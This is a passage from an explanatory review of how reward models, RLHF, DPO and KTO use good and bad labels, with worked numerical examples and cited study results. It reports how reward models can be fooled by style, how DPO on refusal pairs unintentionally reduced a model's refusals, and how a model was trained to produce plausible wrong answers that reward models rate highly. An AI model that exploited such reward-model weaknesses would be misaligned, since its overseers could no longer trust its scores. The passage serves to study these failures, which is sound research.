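Even without deliberate swaps, a reward model can disagree with many of the labels it learned from. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, call this alignment resistance. They compared a reward model from the open-source OpenAssistant project before and after training on HH-RLHF. Both versions predate 2025 and are small by current standards.

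Training raised the model's agreement with the reviewers' choices from 57% to 74% of pairs. In the other 26%, the trained model gave the rejected answer a higher reward. That 26% includes pairs, 8% of the total, on which the model had agreed with the reviewer before training.

The leap-year example with random flips happens to have the same split. In that example, a reward model that always ranks A first disagrees with 26% of its training labels but is right every time. A resistance rate of 26% could therefore mean that the model failed to learn, or that it ignored incorrect labels.

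Revel and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo which answers were helpful and harmless. It rated the two answers the same in 73% of pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model had ranked as reviewers did, but in only 34% of those that both had ranked the other way. When two separately trained models both disagree with a label, the label may well be wrong. The models may also share a bias from similar pretraining text, which the researchers could not rule out because they had no access to that text.

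The reward model learned much of what its developers intended. With other features held equal, harmlessness lowered an answer's reward by 0.85 before training and raised it by 2.09 afterwards, while the bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. But tone still had some influence. When Revel and colleagues had another model rewrite a sample of the answers in a different style without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with reviewers fell from 74% to 71%.

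### Telling a right answer from a subtly wrong one

To test whether a reward model recognises correct answers, researchers use benchmarks in which correctness does not depend on reviewers' preferences. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests how reward models handle subtle errors and differences in style. GPT-4o wrote most of the benchmark's correct and incorrect answers, so a reward model could not succeed just by favouring the stronger model's answers. The researchers used unit tests and known solutions to check the programming and mathematics answers, and people checked the facts in the chat answers.

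In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, which by the Bradley-Terry formula is a predicted preference of 50.2% for the correct one. A longer version of the wrong answer scored higher than both, at 4.66.

Liu and colleagues wrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal comparisons the styles match, and in Hard comparisons the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Guessing would score 50% on each. The best reward model of 2024 averaged 70.1%, but it scored 46.6% on Hard comparisons and about 30% on the Hard comparisons in mathematics and programming.

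For their 2026 study, Wang and colleagues, who reported the length imbalance in preference data, trained a reward model that had the same weakness. They then estimated how each training pair affected performance on the three kinds of comparison, reweighted the pairs, and retrained the model.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in 2024 (Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
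| Gemma 2 9B, original data (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted data (2026) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

Reweighting raised scores on Hard comparisons by 14.2 points and lowered them on Easy ones by 14.0. The model relied less on style, but it was no better at finding the mistake when the styles matched. Wang and colleagues had also chosen the weights to improve Hard scores on this same benchmark. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly. The same weights reduced the style bias in smaller and larger Gemma models, which suggests that much of the bias comes from the data.

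Improving the labels has helped more. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million carefully selected pairs. Human reviewers had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. Guided by the reviewers' verified labels, AI judges then looked for more pairs like those the current reward model was getting wrong. People never checked most of the 26 million labels, but the 8-billion-parameter version still scores 92.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 64.7% for a predecessor of the same size. From its own tests, the team attributes the improvement to the quality of the labels as well as their number.

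RewardBench 2 is harder to pass by luck. In most categories, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. For the factuality questions, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary answers and answers from models they had told to make subtle factual errors. The best system in their results, a 72-billion-parameter AI judge, picked the accurate answer 87.2% of the time, and the new Skywork model did so 84.6% of the time. The true rate of preferring answers with subtle errors could be higher than these scores imply, because two language models decided which answers were accurate and the researchers only spot-checked their decisions. An answer with an error that both models missed would count as correct.

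*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest side-by-side scores. Its system gives a language model written procedures, checklists and tools, and makes it record evidence for each criterion before judging. The system scores 91.5% on RM-Bench and 85.0% on RewardBench 2, compared with 92.8% and 84.1% for the Skywork model. The 2024 finding that reward models do worse than chance when style misleads them is therefore out of date for the best models, although these averages do not show the Hard comparisons separately.

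High scores on these benchmarks may not carry over to other tasks. Chen and colleagues also report results for ranking answers by how well they follow instructions. Skill-RM's rankings had a correlation of 0.524 with the correct ones, but the Skywork model's had a correlation of only 0.133, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. The highest-scoring reward model also does not always train the best policy. In the RLHF experiments of Malik and colleagues, results could get much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even if the reward model had scored well on the benchmark.

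## What training does with good and bad outputs

To change the policy's answers, engineers need a rule that turns a reward model's scores, or the labels themselves, into new probabilities for those answers. That rule determines what "bad" labels add to training beyond what "good" labels provide.

To compare the rules, suppose the prompt is "Name a prime number between 20 and 30" and the policy gives only four answers: A is 27 (wrong), given 50% of the time; B is 23 (right), given 30% of the time; C is 29 (right), given 15% of the time; and D is 21 (wrong), given 5% of the time.

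### The RLHF objective

In RLHF, engineers look for the policy that maximises

average reward − *β* × KL(*π*, *π*₀),

where *π* is the policy, *π*₀ is the reference model and *β* sets the strength of the KL penalty. KL(*π*, *π*₀), which measures how far the policy has moved, is the average of ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) over the policy's answers *y*.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it trained on, so a policy that produces answers too different from those can get high scores that don't reflect their quality. The penalty also discourages the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

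The best policy under this objective has a known formula:

*π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*.

The best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by *Z* so that the probabilities add up to 1. If right answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0 and *β* is 1, the best policy produces 27 about 28% of the time, 23 about 46%, 29 about 23% and 21 about 3%. The share of right answers rises from 45% to 69%, and halving *β* raises it to 86%.

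In both cases 23 remains twice as likely as 29, because the two answers earn the same reward. Dropping a correct alternative therefore would not improve the objective. Training can still drop one, because it approaches the best policy through many small steps, each based on a few sampled answers.

### A policy-gradient step

Engineers cannot apply the formula directly, since *Z* is a sum over every possible answer. Instead, they use a policy gradient. They sample answers, score them, subtract a baseline from each score and adjust the model slightly. The baseline is often the average score of the sampled answers. The adjustment makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely.

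With a baseline, whether an answer counts as good depends on the other answers in the sample. Suppose an answer scores 2. If two other answers score 0 and 1, the average is 1 and training reinforces the answer. If the others score 3 and 4, the average is 3 and training penalises it. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that a reward model's scores can change sign in this way, so they are hard to read as absolute marks. Even a wrong answer will become more common if the other samples score lower.

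A baseline can also remove the signal entirely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If all the answers are wrong, every score and the average are 0, so the model learns nothing from them. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, with 16 answers to each. Nearly 45% of the groups contained no right answer early in training, and about 35% still contained none at the end.

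### Penalising A or rewarding B

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities. Real models do this one token at a time, but the example treats each whole answer as one option.

Suppose a model gives answers A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Penalising A with a step of size one lowers its logit by 0.50, which is 1 minus its probability. The step raises every other logit by that answer's own probability, so B gains 0.30, C gains 0.15 and D gains 0.05. Rewarding B with a step of the same size raises its logit by 0.70 and lowers A's by 0.50, C's by 0.15 and D's by 0.05.

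| Answer | Before | After penalising A | After rewarding B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 27 (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| B: 23 (right) | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| C: 29 (right) | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| D: 21 (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| All right answers | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The penalty makes both the other right answer, 29, and the other wrong answer, 21, more likely. Rewarding 23 makes both less likely. On this prompt, the reward improves accuracy more than the penalty does.

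The loss of 29 matters when it is the only correct answer to a different question. Suppose the same tendencies carry over to "What is the largest prime below 30?" In ten attempts, the original policy would produce 29 at least once about 80% of the time. The penalty raises this to 87%, while the reward lowers it to 72%.

### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues tested this difference by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They sampled eight answers to each problem in every round. An automatic check scored each answer +1 if its final result matched the known solution and −1 if it didn't. Because this check supplied the labels instead of human reviewers, the results show the effect of correct labels, and human labels may be less useful.

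Positive-only training used only the model's right answers, and negative-only training used only its wrong ones. The researchers compared both with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses all the answers, and with a mixture that gave right answers a tenth of the usual weight. The table shows the share of problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in a single attempt and at least once in 256 attempts.

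| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Positive-only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Negative-only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Weighted mixture | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training with penalties alone produced most of the improvement when the model had one attempt at each problem. It did slightly better than training with rewards alone on MATH and slightly worse on the harder AIME problems. Training with rewards alone made the model's answers less varied, and with many attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

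The advantage of negative-only training over the untrained model at 256 attempts is less certain. The two tied on MATH, and the lead on AIME 2025, 53.3% to 46.7%, is only two problems out of 30. Someone who asks a question once gets no benefit from a right answer on the 200th attempt. The extra attempts help only if a person or a program can recognise which answer is right.

The penalties seem to have brought out abilities the model already had. Qwen3-4B can write out long reasoning before it answers, but the researchers trained it with this mode switched off. Negative-only training raised its single-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with the reasoning mode on. Positive-only training did not improve the score.

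Zhu and colleagues' formula also multiplies every change in the logits by the sampled answer's probability. The logit of a token with a 50% probability falls by 0.25, but that of a token with a 99% probability falls by only about 0.01. They consider the smaller reduction useful because wrong answers contain plenty of ordinary grammar that the model should keep. But it also helps preserve factual mistakes that the model makes with great confidence.

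Feng and colleagues tried the opposite, giving confident mistakes a larger penalty. On a question with one right answer, a wrong answer with probability *p* gets a reward of −*p*/(1 − *p*), which is −1 at 50% and about −0.05 at 5%. Because wrong answers now get different scores, the model can still learn from a group with no right answer. This method outperformed ordinary GRPO for both models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, with most of the gain on harder problems.

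Penalties have limits even when the labels are correct. Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably over hundreds of steps of training on penalties alone, but not when they included the small reward for right answers. They tested only Qwen models, which are known to be strong at reasoning. Feng and colleagues also cite work in which weaker penalties helped when the answers did not come from the current policy.

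### Direct preference optimisation

Engineers can also train the policy on preference pairs directly, without building a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do this by rearranging the formula for the best policy:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) + *β* ln *Z*.

*Z* is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, where only the difference between rewards matters. The result is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

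loss = −average of ln σ(*β* ln(*π*(*y*⁺)/*π*₀(*y*⁺)) − *β* ln(*π*(*y*⁻)/*π*₀(*y*⁻))).

As before, *y*⁺ is the chosen answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. The quantity *β* ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) acts as the reward for an answer *y*, so the policy serves as its own reward model.

The DPO gradient raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. It scales both changes by σ(reward of rejected answer − reward of chosen answer), a weight between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 0.5, falls to about 0.05 if the chosen answer's reward is higher by 3, and rises to about 0.95 if it is lower by 3. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the policy's ranking disagrees with the label. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate. The weight also makes mislabelled pairs more harmful, because DPO pushes hardest when the policy has learned the right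 answer and the label contradicts it.

Suppose a reviewer prefers 23 to 27. With *β* set to 1, the first DPO step raises the logit of 23 by 0.5, lowers that of 27 by 0.5 and leaves the other two unchanged. The new probabilities are about 0.30 for 27, 0.50 for 23, 0.15 for 29 and 0.05 for 21. Because 27 is labelled "bad", the probability that 23 gains comes almost entirely from 27, whereas some of it came from 29, which is also right, when training only rewarded 23.

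### How the chosen answer can become less likely

In the four-answer example, each answer has its own logit, so a DPO step always makes the chosen answer more likely. In a real model, answers share the same weights, so changing the probability of one changes the probabilities of others. The loss falls whenever the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens, which can happen even as both become less likely.

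Suppose a model represents each word by two numbers, for negativity and emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). A reviewer prefers "No" to "Never". Subtracting the rejected word from the chosen one gives (−1, −1), so training moves the model towards less negativity and less emphasis. If the word representations stay fixed, a step of size one lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the probabilities began at 85% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes", they become about 69%, 1% and 30%. Training has made "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it has also made "Yes" about six times as likely as before.

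In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this in real models and called it likelihood displacement. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt at a time, using a statement with a preferred and a dispreferred one-word reply. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Some displacement is harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lowercase "yes" replaced it.

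The effect can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs in which the preferred answer refused an unsafe request. The model's refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because training shifted probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

Pairs of similar answers cause most of the problem. To find them, the researchers add up the model's internal representations across each answer, giving a vector *H*⁺ for the chosen answer and *H*⁻ for the rejected one. They then calculate

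similarity score = *H*⁺ · *H*⁻ − *H*⁺ · *H*⁺.

Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly encourages the chosen answers.

These models are small and now old, but the mathematics does not depend on model size. The effect is a particular concern for subtle errors, because a right answer and a copy with one mistake may have very similar internal representations. This is not certain, since measures of similarity in wording did not identify the harmful pairs.

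### Good and bad marks without pairs

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs only a good or bad mark on each answer. Its name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO calculates how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference model did, *r* = ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)), and compares it with *z*, an estimate of how far the policy has moved overall. Training then tries to increase

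- σ(*β*(*r* − *z*)) for an answer marked good;
- σ(*β*(*z* − *r*)) for an answer marked bad.

If the policy makes good answers more likely in a way that also changes the probabilities of all other answers, *z* rises too and cancels the gain, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good answers. But if the update steps are too large, good answers can become less likely along with bad ones, as in DPO.

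KTO also reduces an answer's influence when *r* becomes extreme in either direction, whereas in DPO a pair has more influence the more strongly the policy's ranking contradicts the label. If reviewers mark a wrong answer as good and the policy already gives it a very low probability, the label has little effect in KTO. A correct label on a true answer with a very low probability would also have little effect, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this could stop the model learning difficult material.

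They also prove that DPO can favour an answer that most reviewers rejected. Suppose 60% of reviewers prefer the answer 23 to the answer 27, but the model's initial odds of 23 against 27 are 0.30 to 0.50. With *β* at 1, the best DPO policy multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.4, which makes them 0.45 to 0.50, so 27 is still the more common answer. With *β* at 0.1, 23 would be about 35 times as likely as 27. A strong KL penalty (a high *β*) can therefore preserve an old mistake even when most labels are right.

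In experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. KTO also beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples, leaving about ten bad ones for each good one.

The good examples may still have mattered to that result, because the researchers gave each remaining one about 13 times the weight of a bad one. In general, they recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. Halving the weight of good examples reduced the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6% to 30.5%, and doubling it reduced the score to 45.3%. The researchers suggest giving bad examples more weight only where avoiding harm matters most, such as when preventing toxic language.

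### Which rejected answers help

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined what models learn from preference pairs about mathematics in *Decomposing the Delta*. DPO consistently beat KTO in their preliminary tests, so the earlier ranking does not hold everywhere.

The difference between chosen and rejected answers can teach a model to improve even when imitating the chosen answers alone makes it worse. The researchers trained Nemotron-8B to imitate answers from a weaker 7-billion-parameter model, and its performance fell. They then used the weaker model's answers as the chosen ones in DPO, with answers from an even weaker 3-billion-parameter model as the rejected ones, and performance improved. The gain was similar to that from DPO on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, after an automatic check had sorted them into right and wrong.

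Lee and colleagues then varied whether the answers were right. Using Nemotron-4B's answers to 3,500 mathematics problems, they trained Nemotron-8B to prefer one answer over another in every combination: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong and wrong over right. All four raised the model's mathematics score from about 71.1%. Right over wrong raised it the most, to 73.0%, and wrong over wrong the least, to 71.9%.

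Even training the model to prefer the wrong answer to the right one improved its accuracy slightly. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. This fits the pairs of two wrong answers, since one can be better reasoned than the other. It explains the reversed pairs less convincingly, because the wrong answers would need to be better reasoned than the right ones. Another possibility is that training the model away from almost any answer by a smaller model in the same family helped a little. Either way, a small improvement in accuracy after DPO is weak evidence that the labels were correct.

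On science questions outside the training material, the rejected answer mattered slightly more. Scores were 57.3% and 57.1% when it was wrong, and 56.7% and 56.6% when it was right. These differences are small enough that another training run might reverse them.

In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) looked at a different property of rejected answers, how convincing they are. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to give wrong answers with plausible reasoning. The model earned the highest rewards when its final answer was wrong but a reward model and an AI judge rated the reasoning highly. In one example, the reward model scored a plausible wrong answer 3.34, a correct one 3.21 and an ordinary wrong one −3.13.

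The researchers then used these answers as the rejected half of DPO pairs and the target model's own right answers as the chosen half. The target models had already had reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table gives average scores on seven tests, recalculated from the individual results because the paper's averages divide the sum of seven scores by eight.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
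|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| With ordinary wrong answers added | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| With plausible wrong answers added | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible wrong answers were the only kind that improved all three models, but by less than one point. The average gain of 2.03% given in the abstract does not match these results. Qwen2.5-7B improved on four of the tests and got worse on the other three. The harm from ordinary wrong answers is clearer, especially for the 3-billion-parameter model, which lost more than four points.

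Di and colleagues also tested unreliable "bad" labels by removing the requirement that the generated answers be wrong, so that rejected answers could be right. After DPO on these pairs, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 27.0 on five mathematics tests, compared with 33.3 before any extra training and 34.5 after DPO with the requirement in place. Lee and colleagues' reversed pairs did no such damage, perhaps because both answers in each pair came from the same model, whereas Di and colleagues' rejected answers came from a model trained to reason convincingly.

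If convincing mistakes are the most useful rejected answers, then human reviewers are most likely to choose the wrong answer in the pairs that are most useful for training.

### Whether prohibitions are better than preferences

Results like these have led Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, to argue more broadly that developers should ask people what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. What counts as better depends on the situation and on many interacting qualities, so no set of comparisons can describe it fully. Cheng argues that errors, however, are discrete and finite, and that people can check each one independently. Each prohibition permanently rules out some unacceptable answers, so with enough prohibitions, almost any remaining answer should be acceptable. The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments.

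Cheng accepts that the argument depends on what the model already knows. Penalties can lead to right answers only if the model already gives those answers a reasonable probability. Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, another wrong answer 39% and the right answer 1%. Penalising the most common answer once, using the same rule as before, changes the probabilities to about 41%, 58% and 1.02%. Nearly all of the lost probability goes to the other wrong answer. Further penalties would eventually reduce that one too, but a real model may have thousands of others. One example of the right answer would help far more than these penalties.

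Infinitely many answers can break a finite set of rules, so Cheng's claim that errors are finite is true only of the rules. "Do not state falsehoods" is one rule, but infinitely many answers to "What is 17 times 24?" break it. To apply the rule, a reviewer has to know or work out that the answer is 408. Rules can also conflict. A model told never to give drug doses and never to leave out essential safety information cannot always obey both.

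A policy can also satisfy every prohibition by refusing to answer. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive preferences and proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. But factual accuracy often requires giving a correct answer as well as avoiding false ones. For example, someone who asks for a prime number wants to be given one.

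The experiments Cheng cites support a weaker conclusion. Negative-only training came close to standard methods on mathematics, with a capable model and automatic labels, but performance deteriorated when training continued for too long. Cheng also takes KTO's success as evidence that negative labels carry more information than positive ones, but Ethayarajh and colleagues got their best KTO results when good examples had at least as much total weight as bad ones. Ordinary RLHF also already uses negative feedback, since each preference pair includes a rejected answer.

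If a human reviewer accepts a wrong answer, negative-only training would have the advantage of not directly rewarding it. But it can still make that answer more likely, because penalising one answer raises the probability of all the others. For example, if a reviewer rejects 27 but wrongly accepts 21 as prime, training on the rejection will make the policy slightly more likely to say 21.

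## Whether human feedback makes models more accurate

Training uses human feedback in two stages. The model first learns to imitate demonstrations, then learns from people's preferences between its answers. Comparing the finished model with the pretrained one measures the combined effect of both stages. Some early experiments also tested the model between the stages, and the two did not always change accuracy in the same direction. Those experiments used models from 2020 to 2023, which are now outdated.

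### Results from 2020 to 2023

In the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, preference training started from the model that had already learned from demonstrations, so any difference between the two models came from the preferences. Reviewers rated summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including accuracy, meaning how well the original post supported the summary's statements. Preference training improved all four, and improved coverage of the important points the most. Summaries from the larger preference-trained model received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the demonstration-only model and 23% for human-written summaries. The preference-trained model's summaries were also longer, which explained about a third of its advantage over the demonstration-only model.

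Accuracy is hard to rate. For example, a Reddit user wrote that he was "really nervous and excited" about a first date and "a bit scared". The human-written summary called him "terrified", and the preference-trained model's summary called him "a bit nervous". Both misstate how nervous he was, but a reviewer reading quickly could accept either.

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT fabricated information about half as often as GPT-3, in 21% of answers compared with 41%. They measured this on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should contain nothing that the input does not. OpenAI's post announcing the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), gives slightly different figures and includes the intermediate stage of training.

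| Measure | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

On closed-domain tasks, training on demonstrations produced all of the reduction in fabrication, and preference training then more than doubled the fabrication rate. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, training on demonstrations did not improve the score, but preference training doubled it.

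The two tests measure different mistakes. A model that repeats a popular myth often has the correct information, and a reviewer who recognises the myth can teach it to choose the correct answer instead. Closed-domain fabrication usually consists of an extra detail, which a reviewer can catch only by checking the answer against the source. The demonstration-only model may also have written less, which would give it fewer chances to invent details. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it gave very short answers in a separate test of toxic language.

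The fabrication figures in this table also rely on reviewers' judgments, so they include only the fabrications that reviewers noticed. The TruthfulQA gain did not extend to the smallest InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Preference training also made the models worse at some tasks with known answers, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the decline by mixing some of the original pretraining into the reinforcement learning, but the models still scored below GPT-3 on both tests. A stronger KL penalty did not fully restore their scores.

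In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on internal factuality tests, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback. The GPT-3.5 models were versions of ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, and GPT-4's pretraining was different too. The TruthfulQA results are more useful because they cover GPT-4 before and after RLHF. It was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before RLHF, and most of its advantage appeared afterwards. However, OpenAI had not checked whether the feedback data contained TruthfulQA questions, and it did not separate the effect of demonstrations from that of preferences.

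RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions, which was 73.7% before it and 74.0% after. These results fit OpenAI's description of the InstructGPT training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. That training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. Feedback on that scale can change which parts of its existing knowledge a model expresses, but it is a poor way to teach the model thousands of new facts.

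Other developers' training had the opposite effect on TruthfulQA. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that several models' accuracy on a multiple-choice version fell by 25% on average after RLHF. A caption in the paper calls the decrease slight, so the 25% is probably relative to scores that were already low. Training on demonstrations caused most of the fall, whereas it had caused only a small one in InstructGPT. Different reviewers, instructions and starting models can evidently produce different results, so no single figure describes the effect of human feedback on truthfulness.

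### How accuracy can hold while calibration gets worse

Post-training made GPT-4's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right, a change that its exam scores do not show. OpenAI compared the probability the model gave to each option in multiple-choice questions with how often that option was right. The two matched closely in the pretrained model but much less closely after post-training.

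OpenAI does not explain the change, but the formula for the best RLHF policy shows how it could happen even with accurate rewards. Suppose that on many four-option questions, a model gives one option a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%. It is perfectly calibrated, so its favourite is right 70% of the time. If it picks answers at random according to these probabilities, it will be right

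0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52% of the time.

Now suppose the reward model cannot distinguish right favourites from wrong ones, so it gives each option a reward equal to that option's chance of being right. With *β* at 0.1, training multiplies the favourite's probability by exp(7) and the others' by exp(1), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The favourite's probability rises to 99.9%. The model is now right 70% of the time, but its probabilities would be accurate only if it were almost never wrong.

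An examiner who always took the model's most likely option would have scored it at 70% both before and after RLHF. In this example, RLHF improves the answers a user receives and leaves the exam score unchanged, but makes the model poorly calibrated.

The lost information may still be recoverable. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that when ChatGPT and GPT-4 stated their confidence as part of the answer, those figures were substantially better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their words. Users of such models would therefore do better to ask how sure the model is than to rely on those probabilities.

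Some loss of calibration may even be necessary to avoid errors. Kalai and colleagues' theorem about pretraining applies to models whose probabilities fit their training text. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked for an obscure birthday gives that answer far more often than the text would suggest, so it avoids an error by fitting the text less well. Users need the model's stated confidence to match its accuracy, which does not require it to imitate the training text.

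### Why longer answers contain more mistakes

Reviewers often prefer detailed answers, partly for good reasons, but each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims is entirely correct 77% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time.

The claims a model adds to make an answer longer are also likely to be its least accurate. Suppose the first 5 claims in a biography each have a 98% chance of being right and the next 15 each have an 80% chance. A biography with only the first 5 claims contains 0.1 errors on average, and one with all 20 contains 3.1. The share of correct claims falls from 98% to 84.5%, although the average number of correct claims rises from 4.9 to 16.9.

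A reviewer can reasonably prefer the long biography, since it contains over three times as many true facts. Whether it is the better answer depends on how much harm the three false ones would do. A reviewer who has not found the errors cannot weigh that harm against the extra information. They see 20 plausible facts against 5, and the preference label rewards the extra errors along with the extra information.

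Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that as models trained with the usual methods became better at following instructions, the biographies they wrote tended to become longer and less accurate. The researchers suggest that a single reward covers too many qualities, so accuracy has too little influence on it.

### Making accuracy part of the reward

Lin and colleagues measured accuracy with FActScore, an automatic method that splits an answer into short statements, checks each against Wikipedia and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports. They began with a small experiment on biographies with Llama-2 7B, using 500 names for training and 183 for testing.

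One approach is to train the model on more accurate biographies. The researchers produced these by letting the pretrained model look up information before writing, which raised its score from 39.1 to 55.4. They then trained the model in several ways, all without the search tool.

| Model, writing without search | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Errors per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
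| Imitating its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitating the searched biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, with the more accurate ones chosen | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO with searched biographies chosen over its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The last row is the most surprising. Training on the labels produced the worst model, even though the chosen biographies were, on average, much more accurate than the rejected ones. Errors rose by almost half compared with imitating the searched biographies, and the number of correct facts fell slightly.

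Lin and colleagues argue that this happens because the searched biographies contain facts the model does not know. From a few hundred examples, the model can learn that good biographies mention dates, awards and employers, but it cannot learn those details about other people, so it makes them up. A correct preference label can therefore encourage fabrication if the chosen answer depends on knowledge the model does not have. The same could happen with demonstrations written by human experts.

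The researchers applied their full method to Llama-2 70B, using a broad range of instructions. The model first classified each instruction as factual, such as "Give me a brief history of coffee", or creative, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For creative requests, it learned to imitate human answers, as usual. For factual ones, it learned to imitate answers it had written before fine-tuning, with human answers to similar instructions as examples, so that the training would not introduce unfamiliar facts.

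The next stage used DPO with two kinds of preference pair. For the first kind, the model rated its own answers by how well they followed the instruction. For the second, which covered only factual requests, a separate reward model split each answer into claims, looked up evidence for them and calculated the percentage that were correct. The answer with the higher percentage became the chosen one.

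This raised the FActScore for biographies by 5.6 points over the standard method. The resulting model's answers to general instructions won 51.2% of comparisons with the standard model's, so the gain in accuracy did not visibly reduce helpfulness. Lin and colleagues did notice that the model gave less detail on unfamiliar subjects, which is an improvement for users who would otherwise get invented detail.

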